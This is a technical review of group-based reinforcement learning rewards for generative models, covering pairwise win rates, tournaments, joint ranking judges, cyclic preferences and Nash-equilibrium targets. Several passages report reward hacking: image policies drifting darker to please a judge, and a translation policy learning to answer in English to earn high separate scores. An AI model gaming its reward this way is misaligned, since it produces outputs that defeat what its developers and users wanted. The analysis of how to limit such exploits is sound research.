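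Pref-GRPO has a separate model, UnifiedReward-Think, compare every pair of images in a group, and it uses each image's win rate as its reward. Its developers tested it on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements of its prompt. The policy trained with Pref-GRPO scored 69.46%, compared with 63.62% for one trained on UnifiedReward's absolute scores. The largest gains were in rendering text (12.69 points) and logical reasoning (12.04 points). The images did not become darker during training.

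Wang and colleagues argue that Pref-GRPO works partly because win rates vary more within a group than scores do. The larger spread cannot help by itself, since the algorithm divides by it. Another of their experiments gives better evidence about the cause. They converted UnifiedReward's absolute scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher, then trained on those win rates. This kept the judge and its ordering of the images the same and removed only the size of the gaps between scores.

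| Reward | UniGenBench (%) | GenEval (%) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

In the sample images, discarding the gaps between scores clearly reduced the drift towards darkness. This supports the idea that ranking can limit reward hacking, perhaps because a very dark image can no longer get more than the reward for first place. But an image that wins because it is dark is still rewarded, so ranking weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

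On UniGenBench, discarding the gaps added only 0.70 of the 5.84 points. The other 5.14 came with the new judge, possibly because comparing images is more accurate than scoring them separately, or simply because UnifiedReward-Think is a better judge than UnifiedReward. Having one model judge in both formats would help distinguish these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also reversed each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10%, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46% to 67.92%. Such reversals shrink the expected differences between win rates by 20%, but normalization largely restores them. Random errors also partly cancel out over seven comparisons, whereas a consistent preference for dark images would not, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness to a judge's biases.

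### Elimination and Swiss tournaments

*ArenaRL*, by researchers at Alibaba, compares five ways of ranking a group that differ in how many comparisons they use. The policy is an agent that plans trips using search and navigation tools. Its response is a trajectory, the record of its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. The judge reads two trajectories in both orders and scores each one, and the trajectory with the higher total wins.

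The method that uses the fewest comparisons, N − 1 for a group of N trajectories, compares each trajectory with a single reference in the group, which the policy generates by always choosing its most likely next token. This measures how far each trajectory is above or below the reference, but doesn't compare the other trajectories with each other.

In a single-elimination tournament, the winner of each match advances and the loser drops out, so N trajectories need N − 1 matches to produce a winner. A trajectory ranks higher the later it drops out, and average match scores break ties. A random draw can distort this ranking badly. Among eight trajectories, the best two have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round. The second-best then finishes fifth at best, so its advantage is at most −0.22 instead of the +1.09 it would get for finishing second.

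To prevent this, the paper's recommended method first ranks all trajectories by comparing them with the reference. It then pairs the first seed with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Seeding and the tournament together take 2N − 2 comparisons. Seeding does not protect against wrong verdicts in the matches. If the judge picks the better trajectory 80% of the time, the best of eight wins all three of its matches only 51% of the time. When the judge compares all pairs instead, one wrong verdict only lowers the best trajectory's win rate from 100% to 86%.

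Double elimination removes a trajectory after two defeats. It also takes about 2N − 2 comparisons, and in these experiments it started from a random draw. A Swiss tournament eliminates no trajectories. It has log₂ N rounds of N/2 matches, and each match pairs trajectories with equal records. The number of wins determines a trajectory's rank, and its opponents' wins break ties.

The researchers trained one policy with each method, in groups of eight, and tested each policy on five kinds of travel request. Two judges compared the policy's plans with those of a strong commercial model. The table gives the number of comparisons, counting both orders of a pair as one comparison, and the share of tests that each policy won. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 16.4% of tests overall, 29.7% on the search task (finding places near a location) and an average of 13.1% on the other four tasks.

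| Method | Comparisons, N = 8 | Comparisons, N = 16 | Wins, all tasks (%) | Wins, search (%) | Wins, other four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference response | 7 | 15 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

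The paper concludes that seeded elimination is nearly as good as comparing all pairs. The overall figures support this, but the differences between methods come entirely from the search task. On the other four tasks, all the methods roughly doubled the policy's win rate, and the method with the fewest comparisons did as well as the one with the most. Each task had only 50 test requests, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The experiment shows that tournaments with few comparisons can work, but it is too small to rank them reliably.

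### ArenaRL compared with absolute scoring

*ArenaRL* attributes the failure of absolute scoring to judge noise. For one request, the researchers scored a group of trajectories once to measure the spread, then scored the same trajectories repeatedly to measure the noise. The noise was about as large as the spread. Since the spread from a single round of scores already includes noise, equal values would mean that the judge found almost no stable differences between the trajectories. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

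The main experiment used groups of 16 and seeded elimination. The resulting policy won 41.8% of the travel tests. With absolute scores, GRPO won 16.4%, which was no improvement on the starting model, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO, won 17.2%.

The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but it does not show how much comparison contributed. The baselines used the same judge model and rubrics, but their judge received only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. ArenaRL's judge could detect that an agent had recommended a train without looking up the timetable, which the answer alone may not reveal. An absolute judge given the whole trajectory would have been a fairer baseline.

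The test also resembled ArenaRL's training more than it resembled the baselines' training. Its judges compared pairs of plans and considered the reasoning behind them. One judge, Qwen3-Max, had also supplied the training verdicts, and the other was Claude 4 Sonnet. The judges' verdicts matched those of human evaluators 73.9% of the time, so ArenaRL's lead did not come only from fitting one judge's verdicts, though part of it could have.

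A test on writing tasks avoids some of these problems, because judges scored each text separately and the policy used no tools. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 points on three benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for the starting model. This advantage is smaller than the one on travel planning, but it is better evidence for training on comparisons. It shows that a policy trained on rankings can also do better on absolute scores.

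On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO 25.2%, but these figures count only valid answers. ArenaRL's policy gave valid answers to 99% of the questions, while GRPO's often exceeded the length limit and gave valid answers to only 17%. The two win rates therefore cover largely different sets of questions, so ArenaRL's advantage is clearer in how often its policy finished a valid answer than in how often those answers won.

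The win rate on travel planning rose with group size, from 20.8% with two trajectories per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. The number of groups per step stayed the same, so larger groups also gave the policy more samples to learn from. Groups of two would allow an especially clean test of comparative against absolute judging, because normalization then leaves only the order of the two responses, whether it comes from scores or verdicts. The absolute judge would need to be given the same material as the comparative one.

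A ranking also discards the judge's reasons. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, keep ArenaRL's seeded tournament but have the judge name the steps that decided each match. They then give each step its own advantage:

A_step = A + max(A, 0) · g

Here A is the advantage of the whole trajectory, and g is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for steps the judge named in later rounds. If a trajectory has an advantage of 1.5, its most important step can get 3.0, while steps the judge never named keep 1.5. The method doesn't change negative advantages. It lets training distinguish good parts of a response from unimportant ones, provided the judge correctly identifies why a trajectory won.

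### Ranking a whole group in one reading

A judge can also read all the responses together and rank them in one call. It then reads each response only once, as in absolute scoring, but can compare it with all the others. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge for machine translation. The judge reads a source text and up to four translations, writes a comparison of the translations, ranks them, and gives each a score that must agree with the ranking.

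One of their examples shows why comparison can help. A Chinese sign offers a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. One English translation said "75% off" and the other "25% off". When DeepSeek-R1 scored them separately, it gave both 10 points. When it scored them together, it gave the incorrect "75% off" 1 point and the correct "25% off" 10. Both translations are fluent, but the number stands out when they contradict each other.

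Yang and colleagues measured how often judges correctly ranked pairs of translations from human-rated datasets and a set of difficult texts. The table gives the average accuracy and the result on the difficult texts.

| Judge | Average accuracy (%) | Difficult texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate scores | 56.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, joint ranking | 70.1 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, separate scores | 51.7 | 47.2 |
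| DeepSeek-R1, joint ranking | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| Trained judge, separate scores | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| Trained judge, joint ranking (GRRM) | 64.4 | 73.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 62.1 | 58.8 |

Part of the gap comes from ties, which count as errors unless the reference ranking also has a tie. Two translations that both get full marks are tied, and depending on the dataset, Gemini gave full marks to 28% to 64% of translations when it scored them separately and to 22% to 40% when it saw them together. For the difficult texts, the test paired a human expert's translation with a machine's and assumed that the human one was always better, so every tie counted as an error.

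The Bradley-Terry model learned from comparisons based on the same kind of labels as GRRM, but it scored each translation alone. On average, it came within about two points of GRRM's accuracy. A judge can therefore get much of the benefit of comparison from its own training, without reading translations together while the policy trains. On the difficult texts, though, GRRM was 15 points more accurate.

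Yang and colleagues then used different judges to train a 7-billion-parameter translation model with groups of four translations. gpt-oss-120b scored each resulting translation separately, with a human translation for reference, so the test's format did not favor joint ranking.

| Reward | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 76.8 | 65.7 |
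| Trained judge, separate scores | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| BLEURT | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With separate scores from the trained judge, the policy learned to answer in English when it should have translated into another language. GRRM did not reward this, although its training data also covered only Chinese and English. A correct translation in the same group may have made the wrong language obvious. Absolute scoring can still work well, since training with BLEURT, an older metric that scores each translation separately against a human one, led to results almost as good as GRRM's.

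Joint judging can produce advantages that reflect how much the outputs differ in quality, whereas a strict ranking produces fixed ones. GRRM can score two similar translations 10 and 9, but 10 and 1 when one contains a serious error. If the algorithm subtracts only the group mean, the advantages are ±0.5 in the first case and ±4.5 in the second. Yang and colleagues did not divide by the spread when they trained the judge, and largely kept that setup for the policy. They acknowledge that accuracy may fall for groups much larger than those in the judge's training, and that the best of several bad translations may still receive a high score.

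### Joint ranking of correct answers

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, applied joint ranking to problems that include images, where a program can check the final answer but not the reasoning. A policy trained only on correct answers sometimes derived one result and then stated another. To discourage this, they had a judge, gpt-oss-20b, rank the correct responses in each group by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed.

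For K correct responses, a response that ranks above b others and ties with c gets

s = (b + c/2) / (K − 1)

Subtracting the average of s from each response's s gives a ranking reward between −0.5 and +0.5, which is added to the 1 point for a correct answer. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D is last, their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. An incorrect response gets 0, so good reasoning cannot make up for a wrong answer. Ties are allowed so that the judge does not have to rank one response above another when it finds them equally good. If all the correct responses tie, each gets 1 point and the ranking has no effect.

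The main measure was the share of test questions that the policy answered correctly with reasoning that supported the answer. It was 47.4% with rewards for correctness alone, 52.3% with added absolute scores from the same judge, and 54.7% with the ranking. Two other differences between the setups may have contributed to the 2.4-point improvement over absolute scoring. Only the ranking judge saw the reference answer, and the ranking covered only correct responses, while absolute scoring also gave credit to incorrect responses with persuasive reasoning.

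Jia and colleagues tried three other ways of turning ranks into rewards, including one in which the reward was proportional to 1/rank. The results ranged from 53.2% to 54.7%, all above the result for absolute scores. Any such formula has to set the spacing between ranks without evidence about the real differences, but the choice of spacing mattered fairly little here.

To measure stability, they judged the same responses to 500 prompts four times. The average variance of a response's reward across repetitions was 0.026 with absolute scores and 0.016 with joint ranking, about 38% lower. However, incorrect responses always had a ranking reward of zero, so they contributed no variance. If fewer than 62% of the responses were correct, the average variance among the ranked responses was higher than 0.026. A share below 62% is plausible, since the original model answered only 49% of the benchmark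 questions correctly. Lower variance also helps only if it is lower relative to the differences between responses, as with the signal-to-noise ratio of absolute scores.

How a judge is trained may matter as much as the format it uses. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to score and rank a list of responses according to a written principle, such as a preference for short answers. The model ordered 71.3% of pairs correctly before this training, 81.9% after training on whole lists, and 73.2% after training on the same data split into pairs. But the reference rankings came from four language models that had also judged whole lists, which may favor a judge trained on whole lists.

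Yu and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO on the judge's scores, using only a written principle and 2,000 prompts. The principle was that the model should refuse harmful requests gently and avoid refusing harmless ones. The trained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original and more often offered alternatives when it did refuse. This shows that joint scores can work as a training signal, but not that they work better than separate scores from an equally good judge.

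### The order of responses in a joint ranking

When a judge reads eight responses in a row, their order can influence its ranking. It might favor the first or last response, or judge one more harshly because it follows an excellent one. The accuracy and stability figures for joint ranking do not isolate this effect. Repeating a ranking with the responses in the same order can hide it, because a judge that always put the first response on top would still give stable rewards.

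Gondara and colleagues found a strong preference for the first position in Nemotron 3 Nano, which suggests that the effect could be large for some judges. They found it in pairwise verdicts, though, and it could be stronger or weaker when a judge reads all the responses together.

As with pairs, shuffling the responses turns position bias into noise. To reduce that noise, a developer can average several rankings of the same group. Ranking eight responses in every possible order would take 40,320 calls, but eight calls are enough to put every response in every position once if the developer moves the first response to the end each time. That is far fewer than the 56 calls needed to compare all pairs in both orders. However, each response almost always follows the same neighbor in these eight lists, so any influence from the previous response would remain. Random orders would vary the neighbors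 but balance the positions only approximately.

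## What the policy optimizes when its own samples are its rivals

The usual argument for subtracting the group mean assumes that each reward depends only on its own response. Win rates within a group don't meet this condition, because each response is scored against the others. If a better condolence letter replaces one in the group, the new letter wins more comparisons than the old one did, and the other letters win fewer.

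### Own reward and the effect on the others

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues prove what the average update becomes for any reward that treats the other responses in a group symmetrically. Their theorem uses two quantities for a response y in a group of K:

own(y) = the expected reward of y when the policy writes the other K − 1 responses

ext(y) = the expected total reward of those other responses when y is in their group

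The second is the externality of y, its effect on the rewards of the others. The average update is proportional to

E[ (own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where α depends on the baseline. The gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1, because making y more likely changes both its own reward and the rewards of the others. A baseline from outside the group gives α = 0. RLOO, and GRPO without division by the spread, have α = −1/(K − 1).

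The negative value comes from the baseline. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other K − 1 responses, and the expected value of that average given y is ext(y)/(K − 1). With absolute scores, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it drops out of the average update, as any constant does. When the reward depends on the group, ext(y) varies with y and stays in the update with a minus sign.

In a group of two, α is −1, and the update depends on a response's own reward minus its partner's. Suppose two letters each score 7, and each gets 2 extra points if they differ. Their rewards are equal whether they differ (9 each) or are identical (7 each), so GRPO gives both an advantage of zero and the bonus has no effect.

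### Win rates always average one half

For a win rate, own(y) is W(y), the chance that y beats another response from the current policy. Each comparison adds exactly one win to the group's total, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The total is therefore fixed, and ext(y) equals a constant minus W(y). Leaving out the constant, the update follows

own(y) + α · ext(y) = (1 − α) · W(y)

With α = 1 this is zero, because no change to the policy can raise the group's average win rate above one half. With GRPO's α, the weight on W(y) is K/(K − 1), which is 2 in groups of two and 8/7 in groups of eight.

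This extra weight does no harm if the win rate is the whole reward, because the group mean is always one half and a fixed number is a valid baseline. The weight matters when a developer adds the win rate to an absolute score. In groups of two, the win rate then has twice as much weight relative to the score as it has in the reward formula.

GRPO thus makes responses more likely if they usually beat the policy's current ones. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that the average update from comparisons within a group is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. A small enough step along this gradient gives a policy that beats the old one slightly more than half the time. The new policy's samples are then compared with each other, so the average win rate returns to one half. The reward curve can therefore stay flat whether the policy is steadily improving,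 staying the same or getting worse.

When every group has a strict ranking, the win rates have the same spread in each group, so dividing by the spread does not change this direction. If there are ties or cycles, the spread varies, and the formula no longer describes the update exactly.

Absolute scores can lead to the same objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in groups of two, GRPO's normalized rewards amount to pairwise preferences, because normalization keeps only the order of the two scores.

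### When one scale of strength explains the verdicts

If the judge's verdicts follow a single scale of strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger response has a higher W(y) whatever the policy currently writes. The table shows this for three letters with strengths of 0, 1 and 2, first when the policy writes each equally often and then when it writes the strongest 90% of the time and the others 5% each.

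| Strength | W when equally likely | W when the strongest has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The average strength rises from 1 to 1.85, but the average win rate stays at 0.5. As the strongest letter becomes more common, its lead over the average win rate falls from 0.20 to 0.03.

In an idealized update, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. The average strength of responses then cannot fall, because stronger responses get larger factors. A language model shares its parameters among all responses, so a real update could lower average strength.

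Win rates can also favor a worse choice when its results vary. Suppose the policy can open a letter in two ways. The safe opening always leads to a score of 7, while the risky one leads to 8 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 6.4. The risky opening wins 80% of comparisons with the safe one, and win rates don't measure how badly it loses the others, so training on them favors it. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that such reversals can happen. In its simulations, GRPO with division by the spread also settled on the option with the lower average in all 20 runs. Only subtracting the mean without dividing led to the better option.

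### Training on cyclic preferences

AI judges sometimes have cyclic preferences, and then there may be no strongest response for training to find. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.55 for C. Training makes C more likely because C usually beats A, the most common response. B then has the highest win rate once C is common, followed by A once B is common.

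The idealized update multiplies each probability by e^(ηW), where η is the step size, and then rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to 1. Their product is largest, at 1/27, when the policy is an equal mixture, and it falls as the policy moves away from that mixture. With extremely small steps the product stays constant, and the policy moves in a closed loop around the equal mixture. With larger steps the product shrinks with every update, so the policy swings further and further towards single responses.

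A closed loop also means that training does not steadily increase any objective. If some function of the policy rose at every step, it would be higher when the policy returned to its starting point, which is impossible. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that GRPO's update is not the gradient of any function of the policy unless the preferences have a special form. Bradley-Terry preferences usually lack that form too, but with them the idealized update still raises average strength.

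Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive a condition for such oscillations when developers train on preferences in repeated rounds. Each round pulls the new policy towards a reference, which is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed one. For a cycle of three responses, the equal mixture is unstable if

c² + m²β²λ² / 3 > 1

Here c is the weight of the current policy in the reference, m is how far each win probability exceeds one half, β is the strength of the update, and λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current policy. In the 70% cycle (m = 0.2), with a fixed reference (c = 0) and all comparison responses from the current policy (λ = 1), oscillation requires β above 8.7. If the reference is always the current policy (c = 1), any positive β and λ cause oscillation. Smaller steps and a fixed reference therefore make training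 more stable.

Chen, He and colleagues also simulated this process, using human ratings to derive preferences among four responses. Among 118 cyclic cases, stronger updates or a larger c generally increased the oscillation. Among 4,924 strongly transitive cases, the same changes made the policy collapse onto the best response. The simulations do not show how common cycles are, because the researchers picked a random quality criterion for each pair, which can create cycles by itself. The researchers also did not train a language model.

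### The Nash equilibrium as a target

The equal mixture of A, B and C is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose this equilibrium as the goal of training:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The formula selects the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. If one response beats all others, the equilibrium policy always writes that response. In the cycle, every response wins exactly half its comparisons with the equal mixture.

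*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) measures distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. A policy that always writes A has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because C beats it 70% of the time. The equal mixture has a gap of zero. The paper also proves that errors in the preference model limit how small a gap its methods can guarantee, so aiming for an equilibrium does not correct the judge's errors.

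Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium can represent a divided population better than a single reward can. In their example, three groups of almost equal size have preferences that together form a cycle. A reward model scores one response slightly higher, and the policy that maximizes this score writes only that response. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of about one third, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes change. The argument is weaker for an AI judge, whose cycles may come from inconsistent judgment rather than real differences between people.

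*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single policy can approach the equilibrium by playing against itself. The reward for each response is its win rate against the policy's own samples. A second player would be redundant, because two players that start identical and have mirror-image rewards stay identical. The guarantee holds for the average of all the policies from training, but the last one may still be moving around the equilibrium. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a similar result for its method.

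Experiments by Swamy and colleagues show how the average policy differs from the last one. In one, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each final position lost to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. During training, the robot's final positions swept out full circles. They covered the directions evenly on average, as the equilibrium requires, but any single checkpoint favored some direction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore warns against reporting the last checkpoint of self-play in zero-sum games. Averaging many checkpoints of a large language model takes substantial resources, because all of them must be stored and sampled from.

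To make the last policy converge, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy and use a mixture of the current and initial policies as the opponent. They prove that the policies then approach the unique equilibrium of the penalized game. In a summarization test, they trained one policy by plain self-play and another against a mixture with a weight of 12.5% on the initial policy. A language model preferred the second policy 59% of the time. They did not tune each method separately, and the result does not show that cycles caused the difference. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that a modified update can also converge without the penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

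Practical versions often depart from the theory. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization. The exact form of this method rewards each response for its win rate against the current policy and guarantees that every new policy beats the last. The practical form replaces the win rates with ratings from GPT-4o, adds a stronger model's response to each group, and trains on pairs with clearly different ratings. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. This is weak evidence for the equilibrium theory, because GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, and removing the stronger model's responses lowered the result by at least 6 points in a separate set of runs.

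### Why GRPO weakens rewards for diversity

Developers sometimes reward responses for differing from the rest of the group, to stop the policy from giving the same answer every time. Unlike win rates, these rewards can raise the group's total reward, so GRPO's negative α works against their purpose.

Suppose each response earns a bonus equal to its average distance from the others. An unusual response earns a large bonus and, because distance is mutual, raises the others' bonuses by the same total amount. If Φ(y) is its expected bonus, own(y) and ext(y) both contain Φ(y). The true gradient gives the bonus a weight of 2, while GRPO gives it 1 − 1/(K − 1). The share that remains is

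(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is zero for groups of two, one third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it never reaches one half.

The simplest remedy is to multiply the bonus by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the group size. The multiplier is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. This gives the right average update for any bonus that two responses share equally. It cannot work in groups of two, where the bonus cancels. It also generally fails when the reward multiplies quality by distance, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, because the better of two responses then gains more from the same distance. In exact calculations with rewards of this kind, the best multiplier recovered on average 11% of the achievable group reward with two responses, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

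### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues propose a general correction, Team-GRPO, which sets α to 1. It rewards each response for what it adds to the group:

A_k = K · (average reward of the group − average reward without response k)

To find the second average, the algorithm removes the response and recalculates the others' rewards without it. Suppose two of three letters are identical, all three score 7, and each letter earns up to 2 points according to the share of the others that differ from it. The rewards are 8, 8 and 9, with an average of 8.33. Without the unusual letter, the two identical ones would each earn 7, so the unusual letter's advantage is 3 × (8.33 − 7) = 4. Without one of the identical letters, the remaining two would each earn 9, so each identical letter has an advantage of −2. GRPO would give advantages of 0.67 and −0.33, so Team-GRPO's are six times as large. In a group of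 three, its advantages for differences in quality are only 1.5 times as large as GRPO's, so it gives the bonus four times as much weight relative to quality as GRPO does.

For rewards built from pairwise distances, the correction needs no extra judge calls, because the algorithm already has every distance. If a judge assesses the group as a whole, it must also assess K smaller groups. With two responses, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing baseline from the other response and the rest of the batch. In calculations for groups of four or more, Team-GRPO's updates have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO's.

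If Team-GRPO were applied to win rates alone, training would stop. The average win rate is one half with or without any given response, so every advantage would be zero. For win rates, GRPO already updates the policy in the direction a developer would want.

### Experiments on opinion surveys and open-ended prompts

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers by country. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the goal was to match that country's distribution. The reward for an answer was twice its share in the survey, minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer.

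For example, suppose 60% of people in a country say yes and 40% say no. If a group of two responses contains one yes and one no, the yes gets a reward of 1.2 and the no gets 0.8, so GRPO makes yes more likely. If both responses are the same, their rewards are equal and nothing changes. Training can therefore only push the policy towards always saying yes.

The researchers also trained the model on open-ended prompts with a reward that multiplied quality by distance. They tested it on NoveltyBench, which counts the different answers among ten samples and calculates a utility based on the quality of new answers. The table shows the results for groups of two. The survey error is the sum of squared differences between the model's and the country's answer shares.

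| Training | Survey error | Different answers | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 0.49 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |

On 97% of the survey test items, at least 90% of samples from the model trained with GRPO gave the same answer. Dividing by the spread of rewards within each group did not prevent this. Larger groups reduced GRPO's survey error to 0.18, but it was still more than twice Team-GRPO's. On NoveltyBench, GRPO produced better first answers but less variety. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. With groups of eight, GRPO's utility rose to 4.12 and Team-GRPO's to 4.68.

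These experiments support the theorem for rewards based on diversity and on matching a distribution, but none used a judge's win rates. The extra weight of K/(K − 1) for win rates and the lack of an objective under cyclic preferences are therefore supported only by the mathematics. Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL improved their policies with rewards from comparisons within a group, but neither study measured the direction of the updates or tested whether cycles affected training.

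## Comparison with a reference response

A judge can compare each response in a group with the same reference response instead of comparing the responses with each other. In the simplest version, a response earns 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for losing. This takes one comparison per response, so a group of 16 needs 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. With several references, the reward is the share of them that the response beats.

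The expected reward is a Borda score against a population of opponents that the developer chooses. Unless the opponents are the policy's own samples, the policy's average win rate can differ from one half and so measures how the policy compares with the reference.

### What a win means as the policy improves

If the reference is another sample from the group, a win means the response is better than something the policy currently writes, so the standard rises as the policy improves. A single random reference gives a much rougher signal than a win rate over the whole group, because it only divides the group into responses that are better or worse than the reference.

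The policy's most likely answer, which ArenaRL uses to seed its tournaments, also changes with the policy but involves no random draw. It may not be typical of the policy's samples. If it is better than 80% of them, only 20% win against it. As training makes the policy more predictable, its samples become more like this answer, and the verdicts depend more on judge noise.

An older policy's answers stay the same throughout training, so win rates from different training steps are comparable. A win means that a response is better than the older policy's answer. The drawback is that the policy being trained eventually wins almost every time. A stronger model's answers have the opposite problem, because the policy loses almost every time until it gets close to that model.

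The Bradley-Terry model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the policy starts with a strength of 0, the stronger model has a strength of 4, and each response wins or loses independently. The table shows the policy's chance of winning and the share of groups of eight responses that contain both wins and losses.

| Policy's strength | Wins against the first policy | Mixed groups | Wins against the stronger model | Mixed groups |
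|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 2% | 14% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 64% | 12% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 32% | 27% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 14% | 50% | 99% |

A reference gives information about a group only if some responses beat it and others don't. Judge errors also matter more when the results are lopsided. If seven of eight responses beat a weak reference, standard GRPO gives the losing response an advantage of −2.65. When real losses are rare, that single loss may well be a judge error.

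### QUEST's three reward designs

*QUEST*, which trains a family of models to search the web and write research reports, found both kinds of uninformative reward. It first had a judge mark each rubric criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, without a reference, and about half the scores were close to the maximum. It then had a teacher model write a reference report for each task and based the reward on whether the policy's report won, tied or lost against it. The policy was weaker than the teacher, so it lost nearly every comparison and almost all the rewards were zero.

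The final design keeps the reference but measures how close the policy comes to it. The judge reads both reports together and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. It sees no earlier score that could act as an anchor. A program combines the scores into a weighted total for each report, J, and calculates

score = J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

A score of 0.5 means the candidate equals the reference. The program then converts the score into one of five rewards. The table also shows each band as a share of the reference's total.

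| Score | Candidate's total relative to the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

Under the win-or-lose rule, a report with 95% of the reference's total and one with 60% would both get a reward of 0. With the bands they get 0.75 and 0, so the policy can learn from reports that fall short of the teacher's. The bands are meant to make the reward less sensitive to small changes in the score. They do so within a band, but a tiny change that crosses a boundary changes the reward by 0.25.

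Reinforcement learning substantially improved the policy's results on report writing. This is evidence that the final design works, but the developers rejected the other two designs in preliminary tests and did not train comparable policies with all three. One of the two report-writing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench, also supplied the four main criteria for the training rubric, so its scoring resembled the training reward.

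### Replacing references during training

A developer can also avoid lopsided results by changing the reference as the policy improves. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for long-form writing in *Writing-RL*. For each prompt, they collected answers from the initial policy and four stronger models, and a separate judge ranked them by quality. Training starts with the weakest answer as the reference. When the policy beats it, the next answer up the ranking replaces it.

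They first tested references that stayed fixed throughout training. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter policy on WritingBench, a benchmark scored by a language model.

| Reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Initial policy's answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus's answers | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers | 86.15 |
| Best available answer for each prompt | 82.51 |

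With the strongest references, the policy ended up worse than before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy rarely winning early on, which made training unstable. They also say that when the initial policy's answers were the references, they soon became too easy to beat and progress stopped. But the final score with those references was only 0.18 points below the best result, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations. In this experiment, references that were too weak did much less harm than references that were too strong.

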